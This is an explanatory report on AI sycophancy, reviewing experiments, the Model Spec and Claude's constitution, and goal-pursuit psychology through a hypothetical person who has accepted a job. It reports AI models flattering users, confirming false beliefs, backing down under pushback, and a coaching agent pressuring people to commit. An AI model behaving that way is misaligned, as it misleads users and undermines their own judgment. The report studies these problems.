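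The choice of comparison can explain this disagreement too. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary model with two sycophantic versions and an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. In one study, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary model for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one. People seem to dislike being challenged, but making a model more agreeable than ordinary ones already are does little to improve its ratings.

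People became less confident in their opinion in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6 percent with the ordinary model, but the overall difference among the four versions was just short of statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Opinions changed about equally often with every version.

Naveed and Fain also had 198 people revise emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly across versions. The ratings therefore reflected how pleasant the model was more than how much it helped. But the researchers did not control tone separately from agreement, so people might have rated an equally frank model higher if it had worded its disagreement better.

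When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try approving, neutral and challenging models without labels, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the approving one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people were more likely than the others to say that their chosen model had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A person who asks for approval may therefore enjoy getting it without believing that it is the best advice.

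### Repeated use and other people

A person who gets approval from an assistant once may return for more. In the three-week experiment, people had 12 conversations on topics such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, which the researchers chose because easy approval could do harm. In some conversations the person was still considering the action, and in others they had already taken it.

People who talked with the approving model felt better afterward and intended more strongly to follow its advice than people who talked with the neutral one. But Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in intellectual humility or in how far above average people rated themselves. The clearest effects were on how people saw other people in their lives. Those with the approving model were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They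 also rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral model. That difference is small and the measure was exploratory, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with others.

Even one conversation can make people feel they have talked enough. In another experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an approving or neutral model and then thought about raising it with someone they trusted. After talking to the approving model, they felt more strongly that they had already talked it through (d = 0.26) and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18). The researchers did not track whom people talked to afterward. If Nadia reacts the same way, approval could make her less inclined before Friday to call a friend who would ask what the new flat costs.

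## What do developers ask of assistants, and how do the assistants behave?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and both want the models to avoid flattery. But someone who has already made a choice may need honesty, respect for her decision and comfort, and these can call for different replies. Anthropic has measured how often Claude flatters people who want guidance, though it looked at people asking what to do, not whether they had done the right thing.

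### What the companies have written

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company defines honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, who in Nadia's case could include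 her mother.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI does not want a model to say whatever it expects will please people. A model may take a side on request, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. This seems to allow the model to give Nadia the verdict she is asking for, as long as it would give the same verdict to someone hoping to hear no.

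*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a passage about regret, the one that bears most on long-term interest. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also against one that privately decides what a person really wants. The model should consider how the person might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think, and it can raise these points. It should not treat its prediction of what the person would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

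In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the default style as warm, empathetic and helpful, but the October 2026 revision of the Model Spec removed or cut back language about kindness and loving humanity, which OpenAI classed as style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. The new value of care partly overlaps with that language, but OpenAI defines it by attention to circumstances, social norms and reliable work, and a model could meet that definition without comforting anyone.

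Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people hold themselves to. Claude should not tell even white lies or create a false impression by framing true statements selectively. It may be compassionate in what it emphasises, as long as it does not mislead. Anthropic also wants Claude to care about people's long-term well-being and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives.

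A reply that told Nadia about her career prospects but left out the rent could break the rule against selective framing even if every sentence in it were true.

### Where the principles conflict once a choice is made

Until Friday, the two companies' principles mostly support the same reply. An assistant that compares the rent with the raise is being honest, serving Nadia's long-term interest, and leaving the decision to her. The comparison is useful to her even if she doesn't like it.

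After Friday, she can no longer use the comparison to withdraw, and hearing that she overlooked 3,000 a year may only hurt. But if she asks whether she chose well, a plain yes would be a white lie. Claude could truthfully say that wanting a better salary was reasonable and that many people find such moves hard to judge. This could be compassionate emphasis or a misleading omission, depending on what she concludes from it. If it leaves her believing that the raise covers the rent, Claude has misled her, and she may sign a lease she can't afford.

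Respect for her decision is also ambiguous. It could mean not reopening a matter she considers settled, or giving her whatever she needs to judge it for herself. OpenAI's definition of human agency favours giving her the information while she can still act on it, but offers less guidance once she can't.

The Spec's main example of regret is an angry email that the person has not yet sent, so a warning can still prevent the regret. If she has already sent it and asks whether it was fair, a warning comes too late, and she may want the assistant to take her side against the recipient. The constitution's general principles of honesty and autonomy apply to past choices, but they don't settle how much unwelcome truth a person needs about one. A choice that someone half regrets and can't undo is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers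 and so fail to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

OpenAI defers to people partly because of concerns about its own power. OpenAI argues in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. That argument concerns instructions, but a similar worry applies when people ask an assistant whether a choice they made was morally acceptable. An assistant that told millions of people whether they had wronged their parents would spread one company's view of family duty.

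### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A written rule against flattery does not prevent it. The February 2025 version of the Spec already included instructions for models not to say yes to everything and to push back politely when a request went against the user's best interests. Two months later, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update described earlier, then withdrew it because it was too flattering.

Roth reports in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* that some expert testers had told OpenAI the model seemed "slightly off", but users had reacted favourably and the company went ahead with the update.

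Willison (2025) quotes two of OpenAI's lessons. The company decided that problems with a model's personality or behaviour should be enough to block a launch, and it admitted that it had not made personal advice a primary focus, although people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal questions. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow the Spec. Constantin reports that when OpenAI published the October revision, it still conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

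### How often Claude flattered people who wanted guidance

Anthropic's guidance study, described earlier, also measured sycophancy in 37,657 conversations from March and April 2026. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear.

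| Conversations | Share with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|
| All personal guidance | 9% |
| About relationships | 25% |
| About spirituality | 38% |
| In which the person pushed back | 18% |
| In which the person did not push back | 9% |

Conversations about relationships made up 12 percent of the total but, at these rates, about a third of the sycophantic ones. In some of these, Claude agreed that the other party was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. So Nadia may be more likely to be flattered when she asks whether she was wrong to leave her mother than when she asks about her rent.

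Anthropic noticed that people pushed back in 21 percent of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15 percent in other areas. That can explain only a little of the difference between topics. If pushback raises the rate of sycophancy from 9 to 18 percent, the additional pushback adds about half a percentage point:

(0.21 − 0.15) × (18 − 9) = 0.54

But the rate for relationships is 16 points above the overall rate. Unless pushback affects this topic much more than others, most of the gap must have another cause, such as people's one-sided accounts of their quarrels.

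People who have already made a choice may push back more than people who are still deciding, because they have something to defend. If an assistant brought up the cost of the rent, Nadia might reply, "But I've already said yes, and everyone is so happy for me." That reply contains no new information about whether she can afford the flat. The study gives some reason to worry that the assistant would back down anyway, although nobody has tested this for past choices.

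Anthropic selected conversations with questions such as "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?" Some people who ask such questions also describe what they have already done, but Anthropic did not report on past choices separately, so the 9 percent does not measure how often Claude wrongly approves of such choices. It is also not comparable with the much higher action endorsement rates that Cheng and colleagues found, because they measured how often assistants endorsed actions, while Anthropic measured excessive agreement.

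The classifier's criteria would be hard to apply to some closed choices. Suppose Friday has passed, Nadia is distressed, and Claude comforts her without mentioning the rent. A grader looking for frankness might count that as sycophancy, while another might see no point in raising a cost she knows about and can't avoid.

### Training a model to hold its position

Anthropic used these findings to train two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It identified the kinds of pushback that tended to produce sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's initial assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. It then used these patterns to create imaginary scenarios in which people wanted relationship guidance. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution.

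Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Each new model received the first part of a conversation as though it had written the earlier replies itself, and then had to continue. This makes it harder to change direction, because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. An assistant that has told Nadia she chose well and must now decide whether to bring up the rent would be in a similar position.

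In the relationship conversations, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell across personal guidance as a whole. In one conversation, a person asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, wavered when the person pushed back. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts were not clingy, but that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

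Anthropic points out that many things change between model generations, so it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training scenarios. Its graders may also have misjudged some conversations, and staff checked only a small number by hand. Claude models graded both the training replies and the test results, so the same flaws could go unnoticed in both. The test also doesn't measure how often models flatter people in ordinary use, because it uses conversations that have already gone wrong.

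The transcripts don't show what people did next, which is the largest gap in judging the effects of approval. In 22 percent of conversations, people mentioned they had also turned to family, friends, professionals or other sources. Anthropic could not tell whether Claude changed anyone's mind. It has proposed interviewing people after they receive guidance.

### Approval that people later regret

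In a larger study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found some evidence about what happens afterwards. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of what they call disempowerment, meaning that Claude might lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. A language model first set aside purely technical conversations, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each type. The examples in the table are hypothetical and much milder than the severe cases.

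| Type of disempowerment | How it might affect Nadia | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | She comes to believe that the raise covers her new rent | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgment distortion | She starts to rank salary above being near her mother, though she doesn't really see it that way | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | She sends her mother a message the assistant wrote, and it doesn't sound like her | 1 in 6,000 |

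Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says sycophantic validation was the most common way conversations risked distorting a person's view of reality. In some replies, the assistant confirmed speculative theories with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "EXACTLY". Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of potential disempowerment, at about 9.5 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for those about education and careers.

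People usually invited the assistant's influence, asking questions such as "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", and they tended to accept the answers. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but would not solve the problem, because people also hand over judgments they could make themselves.

Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI model that replaces a person's value judgments with its own risks disempowering her, even when the aim is to help. By that standard, telling Nadia that she was selfish to leave her mother is as risky as telling her that she was right. An assistant could instead ask what she thinks she owes her mother and whether the move prevents her from doing it. The drawback is that the person who most wants approval may also most need to hear how her mother might feel, but the assistant can describe that without deciding which of them is right.

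Sharma and colleagues also found that, when users rated conversations, they gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. There was a similar problem in a scoring model of the kind developers use in training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering reply.

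People rated conversations lower than usual when there were signs that they had acted on value judgments or scripts that were not their own. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, then said things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my intuition". This is some of the only evidence from real use about how people feel after acting on an assistant's reply, but it is limited as evidence about approval. The regret was mostly about messages that Claude had written or coached, not about being told that a past choice was right. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and someone whose decision went well has little reason to come back and say so.

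People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them did not follow this pattern. They kept rating their conversations favourably, and most expressed no regret, even though the consequences included lost money and damaged relationships. A developer that relied on complaints to find harmful approval would miss many of the people its assistant had misled, because they still believed what it told them.

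## When does encouragement help someone carry out a decision?

Nadia may be sure about the job and still dread the move. If so, she needs help to start packing and looking for a flat more than a verdict on her choice. Encouragement might help her start, but if she gets it before Friday's deadline, she might also let the deadline pass without checking the rent. Most experiments on how people carry out decisions involved students working without an AI assistant. Recent trials of AI coaches are more relevant, but they concerned goals that people set or explored during the trial, so the results may not apply to a choice Nadia has already made.

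### From deciding to acting

*Motivation and Volition in the Course of Action* (Achtziger and Gollwitzer, 2018) describes a model that divides a course of action into four phases. People first deliberate, weighing how desirable and feasible their wishes are. Once they commit to one, they plan when, where and how to act on it. Next they act, ideally trying harder when they meet difficulties. Finally they evaluate the result, and may discover they had overrated the goal. The psychologist Heinz Heckhausen named the model after the Rubicon, the river Julius Caesar crossed when he committed himself to civil war, because committing to a goal similarly ends the weighing.

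In the model, people stop deliberating and start planning when they feel committed, not when a legal deadline passes. Nadia may therefore already be planning her move while she can still withdraw. Or she may have signed the contract without feeling committed, in which case she is still deliberating and encouragement to get on with it would come too early.

According to the model, whether a person acts at a given moment depends on two things multiplied together:

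tendency to act now = commitment to the goal × suitability of the moment

Suppose Nadia's commitment is 0.9 out of 1, and a weekday evening after work has a suitability of 0.3 for packing, which gives a product of 0.27. Encouragement that raised her commitment to 1 would increase the product only to 0.30. With her commitment unchanged, a free Saturday morning with a suitability of 0.8 would increase it to 0.72. The numbers are invented, and the model also includes competing goals and better opportunities later, but the example shows why someone who is already committed may gain little from encouragement.

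Helping with plans can also affect the decision itself. Achtziger and Gollwitzer cite an experiment in which people who planned how to carry out one of their options decided sooner. An assistant that helps Nadia choose a removal firm on Wednesday could therefore lead her to decide before she has compared the rent with the raise.

### What the implemental mindset gives and costs

Each phase tends to produce its own way of thinking, or mindset. Experimenters produce the deliberative mindset by asking people to name a personal problem they haven't resolved and list the good and bad consequences of acting or not acting. They produce the implemental mindset by asking people to pick a project they have decided on but not begun, and to write down the steps and when, where and how they will take each one. The mindset carries over to unrelated tasks, which lets researchers measure its effects.

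*Mindset Theory* (Gollwitzer and Keller, 2016) reviews these experiments. People in the implemental mindset persisted longer through difficulties and finished tasks sooner. They also overestimated their control over outcomes, gave a goal's advantages more weight than its disadvantages, and ignored incidental information. People in the deliberative mindset weighed both sides more evenly and judged their chances more realistically.

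The inflated sense of control is more of a problem for risks that seem controllable. In three studies, people rated how likely various misfortunes were to happen to them and to a peer. Those in the implemental mindset felt safer than those who had been deliberating, and the difference was larger for events that seem controllable, such as developing a drinking problem, than for events like catching the flu. Overspending on rent also seems controllable, so Nadia might underestimate that risk while she is planning.

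Optimism sometimes helps, though. In one experiment, people pumped up a balloon on a screen, earning more with each pump but losing the balloon's value if it burst. People in the deliberative mindset stopped about eight pumps earlier on each balloon, so they saved more balloons but earned less money. In a general-knowledge test, the implemental mindset raised women's confidence to a realistic level but left men overconfident. In the deliberative mindset, women underestimated themselves and men were realistic. A boost to confidence can therefore correct or distort a person's judgment, depending on how confident they were beforehand.

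People in these experiments entered the implemental mindset by planning a project, and nobody told them they had chosen well. Their gains in persistence are therefore evidence for helping Nadia plan, but only weak evidence for praising her.

### If-then plans

The most thoroughly tested form of planning is the if-then plan, which ties an action to a cue. Someone whose goal is "I want to be settled before I start work" can use one to specify when she will act and what she will do: "If it is 10 a.m. on Saturday, then I will phone three letting agents." Gollwitzer and Oettingen explain that such a plan creates a strong link between the cue and the action, so the cue triggers the action without her having to decide again.

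In a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants, if-then plans improved goal attainment by a d of 0.65. The latest meta-analysis covers 642 tests, with effects from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on whether the outcome is a thought, a feeling or an action. With effects in that range, if scores follow a bell curve, a random person with a plan would do better than a random person without one 58 to 68 times in 100. Plans worked better when they had the if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal.

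Nadia could use a plan to limit what the move costs her. Her raise is 500 a month before tax, but she expects her rent to rise by 750. She might write, "If a flat costs over 500 a month more than I pay now, then I will go on to the next listing." If she can find a flat within that limit, her raise before tax will cover the extra rent. Before Friday, a more useful plan would be, "If I sit down after dinner tonight, then I will work out what I'd have left each month in each city." That plan helps her do the calculation, whatever she then decides.

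Praise would have to work less directly, by making Nadia want the move more. Intentions do predict behaviour. Sheeran and Webb (2016) report an average correlation of 0.53 from ten earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies, which means that differences in intention account for about 28 percent of the differences in behaviour. But when researchers strengthen people's intentions by a medium-to-large amount, behaviour changes by only 0.36 standard deviations. An assistant's praise would first have to strengthen intentions that much, and someone like Nadia, who already means to go, has less room for such a change.

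The two sets of effect sizes overlap and come from different studies, so they don't prove that a plan does more than praise. The better argument for plans is that they help people start, and failing to start is what usually stops a committed person. *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit* (Gollwitzer and Brandstatter, 1997) found that people completed difficult goals about three times as often when they had formed such a plan. That study was correlational, so the people who made plans may simply have been more serious about their goals.

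### When other people notice an intention

Praise can even reduce effort if it makes a person feel that she has already become what she wants to be. *When Intentions Go Public* (Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues, 2009) tested a version of this idea. In the paper's theory, someone who wants to be a lawyer or a scientist collects signs of that identity. An intention that others have noticed can serve as one of these signs, which leaves her with less need to do the work.

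In three experiments, students at German universities stated an intention related to their future profession. The experimenter either read it in front of them or appeared to ignore it.

| Students | Measure | Intention ignored | Intention noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 psychology students | Days in the next week on which they acted on their own study intentions | 2.70 | 1.92 |
| 30 law students | Minutes spent on practice cases | 45.7 | 41.5 |
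| 29 students aiming to be clinical psychologists | Minutes spent watching a 40-minute therapy video | 34.2 | 29.5 |

In the third experiment, the effect appeared only among students strongly committed to the profession. They watched for 39.2 minutes if the experimenter had ignored their intention and 28.0 minutes if she had noticed it. Psychology students with other career plans watched for about as long either way. A fourth experiment, with 24 law students, supported the explanation. Those who had told a group about their intentions already felt more like jurists than those who had kept them private.

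These samples are small. The 11-minute gap comes from about 13 people, and the difference among all the aspiring clinical psychologists was significant only on a one-sided test. The experimenters also just read the intention or checked that they had understood it, and never praised anyone. The results are therefore about having an intention recognized, and we can only guess at the effect of praise.

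Later research has extended the idea without repeating the original experiments. In one German experiment, nearly all of 124 people gave up 20 cents so that a children's charity would receive €2. The researchers then asked for help with some puzzles. People solved an average of 21.5 puzzles if the experimenter had recorded their donation in front of them, and 29.1 if their choice had stayed private (p = 0.044).

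Other research suggests the opposite. *When goals are known* (2020), by Howard Klein of Ohio State University and colleagues, reports four studies in which people were more committed to a goal, and performed better, when they thought the person who knew about it had higher status. In one experiment, as The Lantern describes it, a doctoral student listened to people's goals, sometimes wearing a suit and posing as an expert on the task, and sometimes wearing jeans and a T-shirt and posing as a community college student. People did better after telling the expert, because they did not want to disappoint him. Klein told Medical Xpress (2019) that advice against sharing goals oversimplifies a single journal article whose results run counter to most studies. He was probably referring to the article by Gollwitzer and colleagues.

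Both findings could be right. A listener who only acknowledges an ambition may make the person feel she has already achieved it, while one who will judge the result gives her a reason to work. Klein says in Ohio State University's *Share your goals but be careful whom you tell* that "you need to care about the opinion of who you are telling". Nadia may not care what an assistant thinks of her. If she doesn't, telling it her plans may give her a sense of achievement but no added reason to carry them out.

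### Praise for commitment and praise for progress

People try harder after an action they see as a sign of commitment to a goal and ease off after one they see as progress toward it, according to research by Ayelet Fishbach and others that Gollwitzer and colleagues cite. After a healthy meal, for example, someone may conclude that she cares about her health and go to the gym, or that she has done enough for today and stay at home. In one set of studies, succeeding at one step toward keeping in shape made people less inclined to take a different one.

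If this applies to Nadia, "You've done the hard part by accepting" could slow her down, because it implies that most of the work is over. "You accepted because you want to do this kind of work, so which flats will you see first?" treats accepting as a sign of what she wants and makes clear that there is more to do. An assistant should use that wording only if she gave that reason herself, since she might otherwise adopt it as her own.

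Praise for commitment can also do harm. If the job is a mistake, a reply that makes her feel more committed makes it harder for her to withdraw, whereas praise that leads her to ease off would at most delay the packing. The research on effort counts more striving as the better result, but that may be wrong when the choice is still open.

### Doubt in the middle

Even a person who chose a goal carefully may begin to doubt it partway through. Psychologists use the term "action crisis" for when progress is disappointing and the person starts deliberating again about whether to go on. Gollwitzer and Keller describe a study that followed more than 200 first-year students at a Swiss university for 18 months, questioning them about a dozen times. Students who had a more severe crisis about their studies at the beginning completed fewer courses in their first year and gave up sooner. How desirable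 and feasible they thought the goal was did not significantly predict who gave up.

The study did not assign anyone to have a crisis, so the doubt may have resulted from difficulties that would have made students leave anyway. Still, it suggests that people do not necessarily give up the goals they value least. If Nadia writes three weeks into the job that she wants to quit, a cheerful "Stick with it, you chose well" would ignore whatever has gone wrong. She may have a bad manager, or she may just be lonely in a new city. An assistant would need to know which before it could tell whether she should reconsider the job or look for company outside work. Asking her to weigh the whole decision again may not help, since people who reconsider a goal they have already set can end up defending it.

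Neither persistence nor quitting is better in general. The Swiss study recorded who gave up, which does not tell us whether giving up was good for them. The case for giving up is clearest when continuing costs more than leaving and no benefit makes up the difference. On money alone, Nadia's fee of 500 for withdrawing equals the loss from two months in the new city:

500 ÷ 3,000 = 1/6 of a year

After those two months, she would be worse off for having stayed, unless the work is worth the shortfall to her. Encouraging her to persevere would then make a small loss larger, as in escalation of commitment.

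People find it easier to give up a goal when they have another to pursue. Achtziger and Gollwitzer cite an experiment in which people who had done badly on an intelligence test could stop dwelling on the result only if they expected to take a new one. Nadia might ask her old employer before Friday whether it would keep her on, so that she would still have a job if she withdrew.

### Trials of AI coaches

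In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set three career goals in one of three ways. Some talked for about 22 minutes with Leon, an AI career coach that ran on Claude. Others answered written questions about the same topics, and the rest only typed in their goals. The researchers analysed data from the 323 people who returned two weeks later and passed the attention checks.

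On a seven-point scale, people rated their progress at 3.45 after talking to Leon, 3.34 after the written questions and 3.02 with no support. Leon's advantage over no support was reliable (d = 0.33), but its advantage over the written questions was not (d = 0.08). People who talked to Leon had more specific goals and felt more accountable for them. They were not significantly more committed or enthusiastic than the others, so a stronger attachment to their goals does not seem to explain the benefit.

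Schimpf and colleagues think accountability is what a conversation adds to written reflection. In their analysis, it accounted for 0.15 points of progress. But they did not assign people to feel accountable, and the total difference in progress between Leon and the questionnaire was only about 0.11 points, which could be due to chance. Participants also reported their own progress, and those who felt answerable to a coach may have reported more of it.

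In a trial by Serena Soh and colleagues, young adults thought through their career plans over four days, either with an agent based on GPT-4o or by answering nearly the same questions in a written journal. In the larger of two studies, which 224 people completed, those who used the agent ended slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful than those who wrote alone. They were also more flexible about their careers, which could be good or bad.

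To find out why, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) examined all 17,930 turns of the agent's conversations in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*. In the larger study, participants worded their plans more firmly as each session went on, with the average rising from 4.11 on a five-point scale in the first turn to 4.32 in the last. Yet as a group they finished the trial less committed than the people who had kept a journal. If Nadia sounds surer at the end of a chat than at the start, that is weak evidence that the conversation has settled anything.

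The agent was instructed not to validate people automatically, but it praised them in 52 percent of its turns and challenged them in about 1 percent. The researchers detected no link between the praise and any outcome. People who received more praise reported more doubt at the end, but they had also started with more doubt, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for that. Every participant received some praise, so the audit cannot show how people would have fared without any.

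Pressure to decide was the agent's only behaviour linked to a worse result. The agent asked each person to settle on a goal, an obstacle or a step about ten times on average, and the people it asked most often ended with the most doubt about their plans. When someone declined to choose, it almost always asked again. Just over half of those exchanges ended in a commitment, but the commitments were weakly worded, with an average certainty score of 3.82. The journal had asked for each decision only once. Indecisive people would get more of these requests anyway, and the link was one of 32 that the researchers tested among 107 people. Nepal and colleagues therefore treat the pressure as the most likely explanation, not a proven cause.

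Both trials compared conversation with an AI model to writing, and neither found that conversation clearly worked better. Feeling answerable to a coach may help people act, but if the coach keeps asking for a decision, they may feel that the decision isn't theirs. That would be a reason to ask Nadia once which evening she wants to start packing, and to accept "I don't know yet".

Two trials of fitness coaches measured behaviour more directly. *Bloom* (2025) reports that 54 people used an exercise app for four weeks with or without an AI coach. The coach changed people's motivation and thinking about exercise more than how much they exercised, and wearable data showed no clear advantage for it. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 13 people spent six weeks using three coaches that differed only in empathy. The most empathetic coach responded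 to remarks such as "I could have done better" as a health professional might, with acknowledgement rather than endorsement. Average daily steps rose more with the more empathetic coaches, although people often found the coach without empathy more engaging and useful. With so few participants, the result only justifies running a larger trial.

### When encouragement is justified

Encouragement is easiest to defend when the goal is the person's own. If Nadia took the job because her father expected it, urging her on would serve his goal. This condition is based more on respect for her than on evidence about results. Schimpf and colleagues found that the degree to which people pursued goals for their own reasons did not predict their progress after two weeks, though they suggest that it may matter more over months.

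The choice should also be sound or too late to reverse. People who are planning how to carry out a decision see fewer of its drawbacks and overestimate their control. Before Friday, that optimism could lead Nadia to miss her chance to withdraw. Once she has compared the figures and still wants the job, it can help her get through a hard month. After Friday, the deadline has passed, but her optimism could still lead her to sign an expensive lease.

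Finally, encouragement should concern the next step. Saying "You can do this, and you only need to book one viewing today" can help her act without telling her she was right to accept. If she books the viewing and finds that she can't afford the flat, she will have learned something useful, and the assistant won't have to take back anything it said.

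## How can a problem be raised once the decision is made?

An obvious way to bring up Nadia's rent is to ask her to list the pros and cons of the new job. This exercise tends to weaken commitment to a plan among people who are still undecided, but it may strengthen it among people who have already decided. Researchers have tested several other ways to get people to reconsider, mostly with participants who made imaginary investments or played cards for small sums. None of those experiments involved an assistant reviewing a real choice, so applying them to Nadia is an inference.

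### Listing pros and cons after deciding

Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012), in *Pre- versus postdecisional deliberation and goal commitment*, ran four studies of what happens when people weigh a goal they have already chosen. In the first, they asked 58 students to name a personal goal, such as switching majors. They randomly assigned each student to name either a goal they had decided to pursue or one they were undecided about. The students listed the good and bad consequences of pursuing the goal and of not pursuing it, and rated their commitment to it before and after making the list. The second study repeated this with 118 students.

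In the third study, 87 adults believed they were choosing between two concentration tasks, although both consisted of the same very difficult anagrams. Some made a final choice, while others were to decide only after trying both. All wrote down the pros and cons that came to mind, then worked on the anagrams for as long as they liked.

In the fourth study, researchers asked 87 students to weigh one of two goals. One was managing their time better, which nearly all students in an earlier survey had decided to do. The other was becoming more creative, which most were undecided about. The next day, the researchers emailed each student a link to a website with advice on their assigned goal.

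| Study | Measure | Undecided | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 students | Change in commitment, 7-point scale | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 118 students | Change in commitment, 9-point scale | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| 87 adults | Average time spent on anagrams | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 87 students | Share who visited the website | 9% | 28% |

People who had decided gave the pros more weight even when they listed both sides. In the second study, they rated the pros they had listed as 80 percent likely on average, compared with 64 percent among the undecided. The two groups rated the cons about equally likely (66 and 65 percent). In the third study, people who had chosen a task thought of more than twice as many pros as the undecided (1.03 against 0.40) and about half as many cons (0.61 against 1.14), though the difference in cons was only marginally significant.

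People who have already decided may think of fewer drawbacks by themselves, but they don't seem to dismiss a drawback once they are looking at it. An assistant therefore has reason to mention the rent instead of hoping that Nadia will put it on a list.

The results agree across four different measures, but each study has a weakness. None included people who skipped the exercise, so commitment might have risen among the decided students because they answered the same questions twice. In the anagram study, the undecided participants expected a second task and may have saved their energy for it, although Nenkov and Gollwitzer argue that expecting more work usually makes people try harder. In the last study, the two groups had different goals, and only 17 people visited the website. The same two researchers ran all four studies, so the studies do not independently confirm one another.

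Nenkov and Gollwitzer suggest that people who have chosen a house, job or college from several excellent options should weigh the pros and cons afterwards, because this will strengthen their commitment. They add that stronger commitment helps only if the goal is worth pursuing. Their advice would suit Nadia once she had compared the rent with the raise and still wanted the job, but following it earlier would be risky.

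Counsellors call this kind of list a decisional balance. Some practitioners of motivational interviewing, a method for helping people find their own reasons to change habits such as heavy drinking, warn against using the list with ambivalent clients. In a 2015 review, William Miller, who founded the method, and Gary Rose concluded that going over both sides equally tends to lower such clients' commitment to change. They thought the exercise could suit a counsellor who wanted to stay neutral.

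The exercise may also be a poor choice for an assistant that wants to stay neutral about whether Nadia takes the job. If Nenkov and Gollwitzer are right, now that she has decided, it could make her less committed if she is wavering and more committed if she isn't, regardless of how good the job is for her.

### Putting more into a failing choice

*Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976) introduced the standard test of escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a choice after learning that it is failing. Participants play a company executive. Some choose which of two divisions receives research money, while others are told that a predecessor chose. They all then learn how that division has done and decide how much more to give it. People who made the first choice tend to put more money into a failing division than people who inherited the choice.

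Nadia would be escalating if she learned that her raise didn't cover the rent and then signed a long lease on an expensive flat to prove that the move was right.

Later attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), Białek and colleagues found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, partly supported the original finding. Staw's scenario is also ambiguous, because a fall in profits doesn't prove that further investment would be wasted.

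A card game avoids that ambiguity, because researchers can calculate the odds. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) reports three experiments with a game based on poker, in which participants could win real money. They paid to reveal cards one at a time and could drop out at any point, losing what they had already bet. In the first experiment, 51 people played 100 rounds each. In half the rounds, the computer placed the early bets for them. People were more likely to keep betting when they had placed the early bets themselves.

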